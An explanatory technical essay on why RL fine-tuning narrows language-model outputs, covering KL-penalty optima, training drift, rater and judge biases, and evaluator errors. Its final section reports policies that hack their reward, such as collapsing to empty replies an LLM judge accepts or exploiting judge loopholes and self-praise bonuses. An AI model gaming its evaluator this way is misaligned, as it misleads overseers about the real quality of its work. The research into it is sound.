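GX-Chen and colleagues checked this condition in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and two high-scoring regions. One region scored 0.75 and had a reference log probability of −4.05, while the other scored 1.0 and had a reference log probability of −5.95. Under the condition, the more probable region after training should switch at $\beta = 0.25 / 1.90 = 0.132$. In the simulation, it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Their remedy, MARA, uses the same condition to adjust the scores of good answers so that their probabilities match.

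The following table applies the formula to four answers, A, B, C and D. The last column gives the exponential of the entropy, which would be the Vendi score of a large sample if the four answers were completely unlike one another.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | β | A | B | C | D | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference model) | – | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% | 3.1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 58.8% | 35.3% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.3 |
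| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.02 | 58.8% | 35.3% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.3 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 0 | 0.1 | 36.6% | 59.7% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 2.2 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 0 | 0.02 | 1.1% | 98.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.1 |

In the last row, dividing every weight by $e^{50}$ leaves $0.50\,e^{-5} = 0.0034$ for A, 0.30 for B and $0.05\,e^{-5} = 0.0003$ for C, so B has nearly all the probability.

The effective number of answers also falls in the second and third rows, but only because the bad answer has gone. A, B and C keep their odds of 10 to 6 to 1. In the last row, the policy has practically lost two answers that the evaluator scored at 0.9. If that gap of 0.1 is noise in the evaluator, there was no good reason to lose them. With these scores, A stays more probable than B only while $\beta$ is above $0.1/\log(0.50/0.30) = 0.196$.

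### Turning the KL penalty round

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is called reverse KL, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi)$ is called forward KL. Textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", which suggests that developers could prevent collapse by switching to forward KL.

The textbook picture comes from fitting a simple curve to a complicated distribution. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, and minimising forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence. In reinforcement learning, the direction of the penalty also changes the target itself. The best policy under a forward penalty is

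$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula assumes that the reference model gives some probability to a top-scoring answer.) Tied answers have the same denominator, so they again keep the reference model's odds.

With scores of 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0 for answers A, B, C and D, and $\beta = 0.02$, the forward penalty gives B 89%, A 9%, C 1% and D 0.3%. B's probability is lower than the 98.8% it gets under reverse KL, but lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 raises it to 99.4%. As $\beta$ falls, the probabilities of the lower-scoring answers shrink in proportion to $\beta$ rather than exponentially, though the policy still concentrates on B.

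GX-Chen and colleagues also proved that maximising the score with a forward-KL penalty is not, in general, the same as minimising forward KL to any fixed target, so forward KL's reputation for mass-covering does not apply to it. Dymetman favours choosing a target first and then fitting the policy to it by minimising forward KL, a method that avoids this objection.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the direction of the KL penalty. They studied models that get better at solving problems on the first attempt but worse at solving them within several attempts, and they treat the standard reverse KL as a neglected cause. According to Dymetman, forward KL and the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence improved both results in their experiments. The two positions are compatible. A forward penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving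 any answer the reference model would give approaches zero, which can preserve much of the variety over a finite training run. But if the penalty is weak and the scores are unequal, the best policy is still not varied.

### How likelier answers pull ahead during training

Training can make a model give only one answer even when scores are tied, although the best policy would then keep the reference model's odds. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave a score of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a model that gave only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached the best policy, because that policy would still favour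 1, as the reference model does.

Sinha and colleagues offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. They reduce the policy to a choice between $K$ outcomes. Each outcome has an adjustable number $z_i$, and its probability is $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Training raises the expected score by moving the numbers along its gradient in tiny steps. Write $\bar r = \sum_k p_k r_k$ for the average score and $a_i = r_i - \bar r$ for the advantage of outcome $i$. The gradient is then

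$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\, a_i$$

and since $\log(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$, the odds between two outcomes change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\, a_i - p_j\, a_j$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because the policy learns from its own samples. An outcome that makes up half of the samples contributes to the update ten times as often as one that makes up a twentieth.

If the four answers from before score 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average score is 0.85, so A, B and C each have an advantage of 0.15. Multiplying this by their probabilities gives 0.075 for A, 0.045 for B and 0.0075 for C. A gains on B and C although the evaluator rates all three the same. A then appears in more samples, so its product grows relative to theirs and its lead widens. Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each score by the outcome's frequency to cancel the factor $p_i$.

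Two other papers describe the same mechanism. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tracked every probability in a small simulated policy with three correct outputs throughout training. The odds of the initially most likely correct output against the others kept growing until it had most of the probability. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a rule for which answers gain. If the probabilities of the good answers are rescaled to add up to 1, an answer's share grows when it is larger than the collision probability of those shares. For A, B and C the shares are 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06 and the collision probability is 0.47, so only A grows.

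Sinha and colleagues also built a grid in which 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 to another, with the same reward for both. GRPO found both outcomes early in training, but by the end nearly every sample reached the one with 35 paths, even though the objective included an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability. If the bonus applied to paths, it would not have equalised the outcomes, because spreading probability evenly over all 42 paths would still send 83% of the samples to the first outcome. Text has the same structure, because one piece of advice may have many natural wordings and another only a few.

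### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues' equation supports a narrower claim than their statement that collapse is inevitable whenever training maximises expected return, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or optimisation algorithm.

If every answer has the same score, every advantage is zero and the equation predicts no drift. The probabilities of good answers drift apart only while bad answers remain. In the four-answer example, the advantage of A, B and C always equals D's remaining probability, so the drift slows as D disappears.

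It is possible to work out how far the drift goes. As training proceeds, the sum of all four $z_i$ stays constant, and so do the differences $e^{-z_i} - e^{-z_j}$ among the three good answers. These constants fix the whole path:

| Bad answer D | A | B | C | Training time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 30% | 5% | 0 |
| 1% | 74% | 23% | 2.3% | 63 |
| 0.1% | 88% | 11% | 0.9% | 585 |

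With unlimited training time, A would end up with all the probability, so Sinha and colleagues are right about the limit. But reaching the third row takes about nine times as long as reaching the second, and B still has 11% of the probability when only one answer in a thousand is wrong. A developer who stops training when the score levels off would have a policy that had narrowed but not collapsed completely. GRPO speeds up the drift because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a large group with 1% bad answers, this gives each good answer an advantage of about 0.10 instead of 0.01.

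The result also depends on the algorithm. The natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each $z_i$ affects the distribution, removes the factor $p_i$ in this simple setting. The odds then change at the rate $r_i - r_j$, so the odds between tied answers never change. The abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper describes this linear law, but their theorem includes the probabilities, and the argument about tied scores depends on them.

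Their claim that the initial values of $p_i a_i$ decide which outcome wins also needs correcting. Suppose that A and C score 0.9, B scores 0.95 and D scores 0. The average is 0.78, and the initial value of $p_i a_i$ is 0.060 for A and 0.051 for B, so A gains faster at first. But as D disappears, the average rises above 0.9, A's advantage turns negative, and the policy eventually collapses onto B, the highest-scoring answer. With real samples, this also requires that B keep being sampled until the average passes 0.9.

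A KL penalty changes the objective and therefore the point at which training comes to rest. The penalty replaces each score with

$$\tilde r_i = r_i - \beta \log\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)}$$

and the probabilities stop moving only when all the $\tilde r_i$ are equal, which happens exactly at $\pi^*$. Suppose that A has drifted to 74%, as in the second row of the table, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalised scores are then 0.96 for A, 1.03 for B and 1.08 for C, so A starts to lose probability and the other two recover. With tied scores, the penalty does more than delay the collapse, because it moves the end point back to the reference model's odds.

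The recovery can be very slow, however, because the update still multiplies C's push by C's own probability, now 2.3%. At that probability, 83% of groups of eight samples would not contain C, and an answer missing from the samples gets no direct push back up. Together with the weakening of the penalty under GRPO, this could explain why runs of the 1-or-2 experiment ended so far from their best policy, although GX-Chen and colleagues did not separate these causes.

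### A probability above zero

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to write faulty steps in mathematical solutions and another to detect them. They added a KL penalty and an entropy bonus for both models, and in an appendix they use a theorem to argue that these additions prevent mode collapse altogether.

The best policy is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, and the exponential is always positive. If the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero (full support), the best policy does too. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the model that writes the faulty steps cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution.

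The theorem is correct, but a positive probability can be far too small to matter. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, the formula guarantees only that

$$\pi^*(y) \;\geq\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the guarantee is only that an answer keeps at least $4 \times 10^{-44}$ of its original probability. In the last row of the four-answer table, D has a probability of about $10^{-22}$, so a trillion samples would almost certainly not include it. Even C, with a score of 0.9, would appear about once in 900 samples.

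Juneja and colleagues note themselves that the policy concentrates near the best-scoring actions as the coefficient approaches zero, and their own settings are already low. They used 0.01 for both the penalty and the bonus. Adding an entropy bonus with coefficient $\eta$ changes the best policy to

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}}\; e^{\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\eta}}$$

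The bonus flattens the reference model's distribution, which makes its less likely answers more probable when scores tie. If $\beta$ and $\eta$ are both 0.05 and A, B and C all score 1, their probabilities are 48%, 37% and 15%, so C has nearly three times the share it gets from the KL penalty alone. When scores differ, the higher-scoring answer can still dominate. With both coefficients at 0.01, a gap of 1 in expected payoff multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

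Full support does not distinguish a collapsed language model from a varied one, because the final step of a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. This holds before and after training, with or without a penalty, so even a model that tells the same story in 99.99% of its samples has full support.

### Right-or-wrong scores and targets out of reach

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the best of all possible distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. Dymetman asks what happens when the network cannot represent $\pi^*$ and the evaluator gives only a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one.

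Without a penalty, such scores do not determine a single best policy. A policy that always gives the same correct answer has an expected score of 1, and so does a policy that spreads its probability over every correct answer. Adding a KL penalty and letting $\beta$ approach zero selects one of these policies, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. It is the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Of all policies that are never wrong, it is the closest to the reference model. For the four answers with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the filtered model gives A 59%, B 35% and C 6%.

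A moderate coefficient already comes very near to this ideal. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ is right 99.96% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ further adds almost nothing when the model can represent the target, and it can do harm when the model cannot. To see why, compare the objective for two policies:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \big[\mu_{\pi'} - \mu_{\pi}\big] - \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

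Here $\mu$ is the share of correct answers. As $\beta$ shrinks, a small gain in correctness can outweigh a large loss of variety. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time, and its total variation distance from the filtered model is 0.07. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer, and its distance is 0.54. The second policy has the higher objective once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064.

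A language model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, since it only has to make each next token nearly certain. Matching the filtered model is harder, because the right probability for each token may depend on which continuations turn out correct much later. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that, for some simple checkers, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered model exactly.

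Dymetman demonstrated the effect on sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last symbols are the same, which is true of 9 of the 27. The reference model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy takes only the previous symbol as input, so it generates the last symbol without access to the first. Dymetman computed every probability and gradient exactly, so the results contain no sampling noise.

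| β | Most likely sequences | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 000: 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 000: 99.3% | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 000: 99.6% | 0.04 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. The trained policy stops producing any of these six. At small $\beta$, its total variation distance from the filtered model is about 0.67, while another policy with the same restriction gets within 0.37.

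That comparison makes the collapse look worse than it is, because the restricted model has to give up either variety or correctness. The restricted policy that best fits the filtered model by forward KL is right only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model. A developer who needs correct answers might reasonably prefer the collapsed policy. Large language models are far more flexible than this toy model, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. It is unknown how much of the collapse in large models comes from targets they cannot represent.

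Dymetman then removed this restriction by repeating the experiment with a policy that could see both earlier symbols and could therefore represent the filtered model exactly. Training from the reference model at small $\beta$ still led to collapse, because strong early pressure towards correctness drove the policy onto very few sequences before it came near the ideal policy. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse.

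## Why learned evaluators favour conventional and majority answers

When several answers have exactly the same score, the best policy keeps the relative odds that the reference model gave them. Learned evaluators seldom produce exact ties, because the people who compare answers and the language models that grade them favour some answers over others of equal quality. With a small $\beta$, these slight differences determine which answer the policy ends up giving, even if the evaluator never prefers a bad answer to a good one.

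### A preference for familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. They relate it to older findings in psychology, such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something simply because they have encountered it before.

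A raw language model gives typical text a high probability, so Zhang and colleagues use that probability to measure typicality. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out. With this reward, the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

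$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The bias raises the original odds between equally good answers to the power $\gamma$. The good answers A, B and C from the earlier example had odds of 10 to 6 to 1. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, then $\gamma = 2$ and the odds become 100 to 36 to 1, which gives A 73%, B 26% and C 0.7%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.025 makes $\gamma = 5$, which gives A 93% and leaves C appearing about once in 108,000 samples. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the bias is already in the choices it learns to predict.

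To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each answer was by its average log probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65. Under the fitted model, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

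Part of this effect may be a preference for better writing, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer text may also be easier to predict. The regression doesn't control for length either, though raters often favour longer answers.

The estimates also need rescaling before they go into the formula for $\gamma$, because they refer to the average log probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. Using 0.57 directly with $\beta = 0.05$ would give an exponent of 12.4. For answers of 200 tokens, 0.57 has to be divided by 200, and the exponent is only $1 + 0.57/(0.05 \times 200) = 1.06$. If one such answer has an average log probability 0.1 higher than another's, the bias multiplies the odds in its favour by about 3 at $\beta = 0.05$ and by about 300 at $\beta = 0.01$. On these figures, typicality bias severely narrows the range of long answers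 only when the KL penalty is weak.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a simpler test on four preference datasets. Five raw models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. Agreement was lowest on human comparisons of summaries, at 52% to 56%, and was 58% to 60% on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preferences. This test is weaker evidence of bias because it does not control for answer quality. A raw model that had learned something about good writing would agree with unbiased raters more than half the time.

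### Predictable stories and LLM judges

LLM judges may also favour predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites an earlier study by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that judges score text they can easily predict higher than human raters do. Since further training makes a model's own writing more predictable, it might also strengthen this bias when the model acts as a judge.

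Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each published stage of training. Each model judged 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family, and the analysis controlled for length. The raw OLMo-2 model slightly favoured the more predictable story, by about 2 percentage points on an average pair. For the same gap in predictability, the HelpSteer estimate implies a preference of about 6 points among human raters, although they rated a different kind of text.

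Training barely changed the judges' preferences. The finished OLMo-2 model favoured the more predictable story only slightly more than the raw model did, and Zephyr's judges, if anything, favoured the less predictable one. Yet the finished models' own stories were about 8% (OLMo-2) and 24% (Zephyr) less surprising per token, as measured by the other family's raw model. The study used only ten story prompts, so it cannot rule out that training doubled OLMo-2's small preference. It also provides little evidence about the much larger judges that developers now use to supply rewards. It shows that a model's writing can become more conventional without a matching change in its judgements.

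### One score for people who disagree

Raters who had no taste for the familiar would still disagree with each other, and a reward model has to turn their disagreement into one number per answer. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the first of two answers and 40% prefer the second. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly gives the first answer a score that is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. The best policy then multiplies the reference model's odds by

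$$e^{0.405/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows how often the policy gives the majority's answer, for three different reference models.

| β | Reference model: 50% majority answer | Reference model: 80% | Reference model: 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 93.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The policy reproduces the 60/40 split only when $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model is neutral. At $\beta = 0.05$, an answer that 40% of people prefer appears about once in 3,300 samples. Without a penalty, a 51% majority is enough to remove the other answer completely.

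Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". They attribute it mainly to the reference model. If the reference model already gives one of two answers nearly all the probability, the best policy does too, even at $\beta = 1$ and with a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with a related one does not remove the problem. They propose changing the penalty so that the policy's probabilities match the preferences in the reward model.

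When Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to the same prompt from a reference model, Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one of them almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer that is ten tokens longer is 1,024 times less likely. But a model can express the same opinion in thousands of ways, so a tiny probability for one long wording does not show that the model rarely expresses that opinion.

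Collecting more preference data does not restore the minority's answer. Ten thousand comparisons would estimate the 60% figure to within about one percentage point, but with $\beta = 0.1$ and a neutral reference model, the policy would still give the majority's answer about 98% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning differs, as Skobelev and colleagues note, because training on answers split 60/40 teaches the model to produce both, whereas comparisons teach a reward model which one to rank higher.

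When there are more than two possible answers, the one with the highest reward can be one that few people like best. Skobelev and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that fitting one reward to people who judge by different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win pairwise comparisons. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a secure job for a risky one. Of the raters, 45% like "take it" best, 45% like "stay" best, and 10% like a list of pros and cons best. Both larger groups rank the list second, and the remaining 10% split evenly on their second choice. The list wins the Borda count because 55% of raters prefer it to "take it" and 55% prefer it to "stay".

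The list beats each of the other two answers in 55% of comparisons, so a reward model that predicts every win rate correctly scores it 0.20 higher than the others. If the reference model gives all three answers the same probability, the best policy produces the list 79% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 97% at $\beta = 0.05$, although nine in ten raters would have preferred a different answer.

Real raters do disagree this much on open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports 31,250 human judgements of answers to such requests, with 25 people judging each item. Annotators often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. The scores of reward models and LLM judges also matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the annotators, even when overall quality was similar. An evaluator may therefore fail to identify even the majority's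 choice on requests where the policy should keep producing several answers, and the policy will still concentrate on whichever answer scores higher.

### Answers scored one at a time

Some preferences concern a collection of answers and cannot appear in the score of any single answer. Suppose thirty pupils each ask a model for the opening of a story. The evaluator gives one opening 0.91 and twenty-nine others 0.90 each. If every pupil gets the first opening, the average score is 0.91. If each gets a different one, the average is 0.9003. A teacher would almost certainly prefer thirty different openings, but training favours repeating the first.

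The average score, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, counts the thirtieth copy of an opening as much as the first. The KL penalty does not measure repetition either. If the reference model repeats an opening, the penalty discourages the policy from producing it less often.

GRPO does not solve this problem, because the judge still grades each answer separately before GRPO compares the grades within a group. If all eight answers in a group tell the same story and get the same grade, the update does not push the model towards a different story.

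The limitation is clearest in requests for random choices. A rater who sees the answer "7" to a request for a random number from 1 to 10 cannot tell whether the model chooses evenly or always says 7. If every number gets the same score, the reward does not push the model to choose more evenly. If raters think 7 looks slightly more random than the other numbers, always saying 7 gets the highest average reward.

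New rounds of ratings might help if raters saw many of the policy's answers and marked down those they were tired of seeing. The reward model would then score the current top answer lower. But with a weak penalty, the policy would probably move to the next highest-scoring answer and repeat that one, since the reward model would still score each answer separately.

Language models often reuse character names in fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two randomly chosen characters had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if a model chose evenly among 14 names. Elara and Elias were among the most frequent. A judge who reads only one story can't see this repetition, and so has no reason to object to a character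 named Elara.

Evaluators may not be the only cause. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its further training data. A judge that scores stories one at a time would neither have created nor corrected that habit.

Different models may also repeat one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers centred on the idea that time is a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that time is among the least varied topics they examined. They add that *Artificial Hivemind* collected no human answers as a baseline, and instead compared how similar answers were within one prompt and across unrelated prompts. Any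 two answers to the same question will share some content. The river example shows that a judge reading one metaphor would miss the repetition, but it doesn't show that people's answers would have been much more varied.

### What one reward model learned to reward

The effects described so far would arise even if a reward model predicted its raters' choices perfectly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined how closely a real reward model follows those choices. The study used 160,800 pairs of conversations from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two texts. It compared a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant before and after training on this dataset.

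GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. Revel and colleagues then estimated how much each feature added to the score with the others held constant. The model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before training on the dataset and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

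In 26% of pairs, the trained model still gave a higher score to the text that people had rejected, down from 43% before training. In 8% of all pairs, the model agreed with the human choice before training but not after.

Many of these disagreements probably come from unclear or mistaken human choices. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 73% of the pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness. When it chose one response over the other, its choice matched the human one in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked as people did, but in only 34% of those that both had ranked the other way. The 74% rate of agreement with people is also close to the 73% rate at which OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another, though on different data. GPT-4 Turbo's labels are not a neutral standard, because two language models may share a bias and because Revel and colleagues found that some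 labels changed when another model assigned them.

They also tested whether tone alone could change the ranking. Another language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning, and agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected text rose by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred text became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected text became more positive. These effects are small, since a factor of 1.13 raises a 10% chance of switching to about 11%. Changes in eloquence had no statistically significant effect in this test.

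A small bonus can matter much more once a policy trains against it. The reward model's bonus for eloquence is 0.81 points on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would multiply the odds of an eloquent answer over an equally helpful plain one by about 3,300. Revel and colleagues did not train a policy, so this figure is a calculation, not an observed result. The reward model they studied has 435 million weights, which is small by current standards, and a larger one may give eloquence a different bonus.

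## How training converges on text the evaluator wrongly rewards, and attempts to repair the evaluator

A policy trained against a reward model that overrates eloquence may still give usable answers. Evaluators also make worse mistakes, such as passing a reply with no useful content. Even if an evaluator rarely makes such a mistake, training can make the reply it wrongly passes the policy's usual one.

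### Why errors attract the policy

Suppose a judge gives every reasonable answer to a prompt 0.8 but gives an empty reply 1.0, and the reference model produces the empty reply once in a thousand samples. Under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the empty reply by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. The best policy then gives the empty reply 5% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$ and 96% of the time at $\beta = 0.02$. The judge scores 99.9% of the reference model's samples correctly, so it would do very well in a test on ordinary answers.

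Training reinforces an evaluator's error even more strongly if the error works on many prompts. A correct answer to one question usually earns no reward on the next, but text that the judge accepts on every prompt is rewarded each time, and all those updates push the policy in the same direction. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) describes this problem for rubrics, which often repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized". A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary meets that criterion whatever the content. Its answers to different prompts then become more alike, and comparing several answers to the same prompt can miss this.

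*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run in which the policy's replies shrank to under 30 tokens of empty text that the LLM judge accepted. The policy had collapsed and was also hacking its reward.

A judge usually has several weaknesses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which one a policy would exploit first. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. Training can reinforce a bad reply only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates:

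$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot a$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that are of a given bad kind, and $a$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that kind. The policy began exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The kind with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only 6.

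On its own, the starting model wrote such replies in only 19 of 174,760 samples, so Lyu and colleagues had added examples to the fine-tuning data. Control runs without these examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. What a model learns to imitate before reinforcement learning therefore affects which of the evaluator's errors it can later exploit.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. This may be because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. If it accepts six, each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.58. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only accepted answer in its group, so it changes the policy much more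 than it would on an easier problem.

A wrongly rewarded feature also spreads sooner when it tends to appear in good answers, because training reinforces good answers along with any feature they share. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this by training Qwen3-4B on a judge's grade plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with one chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They then compared the odds of the feature in good and bad answers early in training. In the run where the feature was least associated with good answers (an odds ratio of 0.53), exploitation began at step 478. In the three runs with ratios above 0.9, it began between steps 68 and 116.

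Training without a bonus raised the model's score on HealthBench from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In two of the eight settings, the policy never learned to produce the planted feature.

### The rise and fall of real quality

Training on an imperfect score often improves answers at first and makes them worse later, an effect called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this effect develops during training. Paying people to judge answers throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion weights instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion weights on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold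 score.

They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$. For reinforcement learning and for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of $n$ answers, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its data. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$. It returns to its starting level at $\log d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large as at the peak. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the same calculation shows that the gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

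Best-of-$n$ sampling involves no training, so an evaluator's errors can lower quality through selection alone. Kirk and colleagues found no loss of variety across posts when a reward model picked the best of 16 summaries. This suggests that overoptimisation and narrowing can occur separately, though Gao and colleagues did not track variety.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Their gold model is a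 simplified stand-in for people, because it labels every pair without noise and has the same architecture as the proxies.

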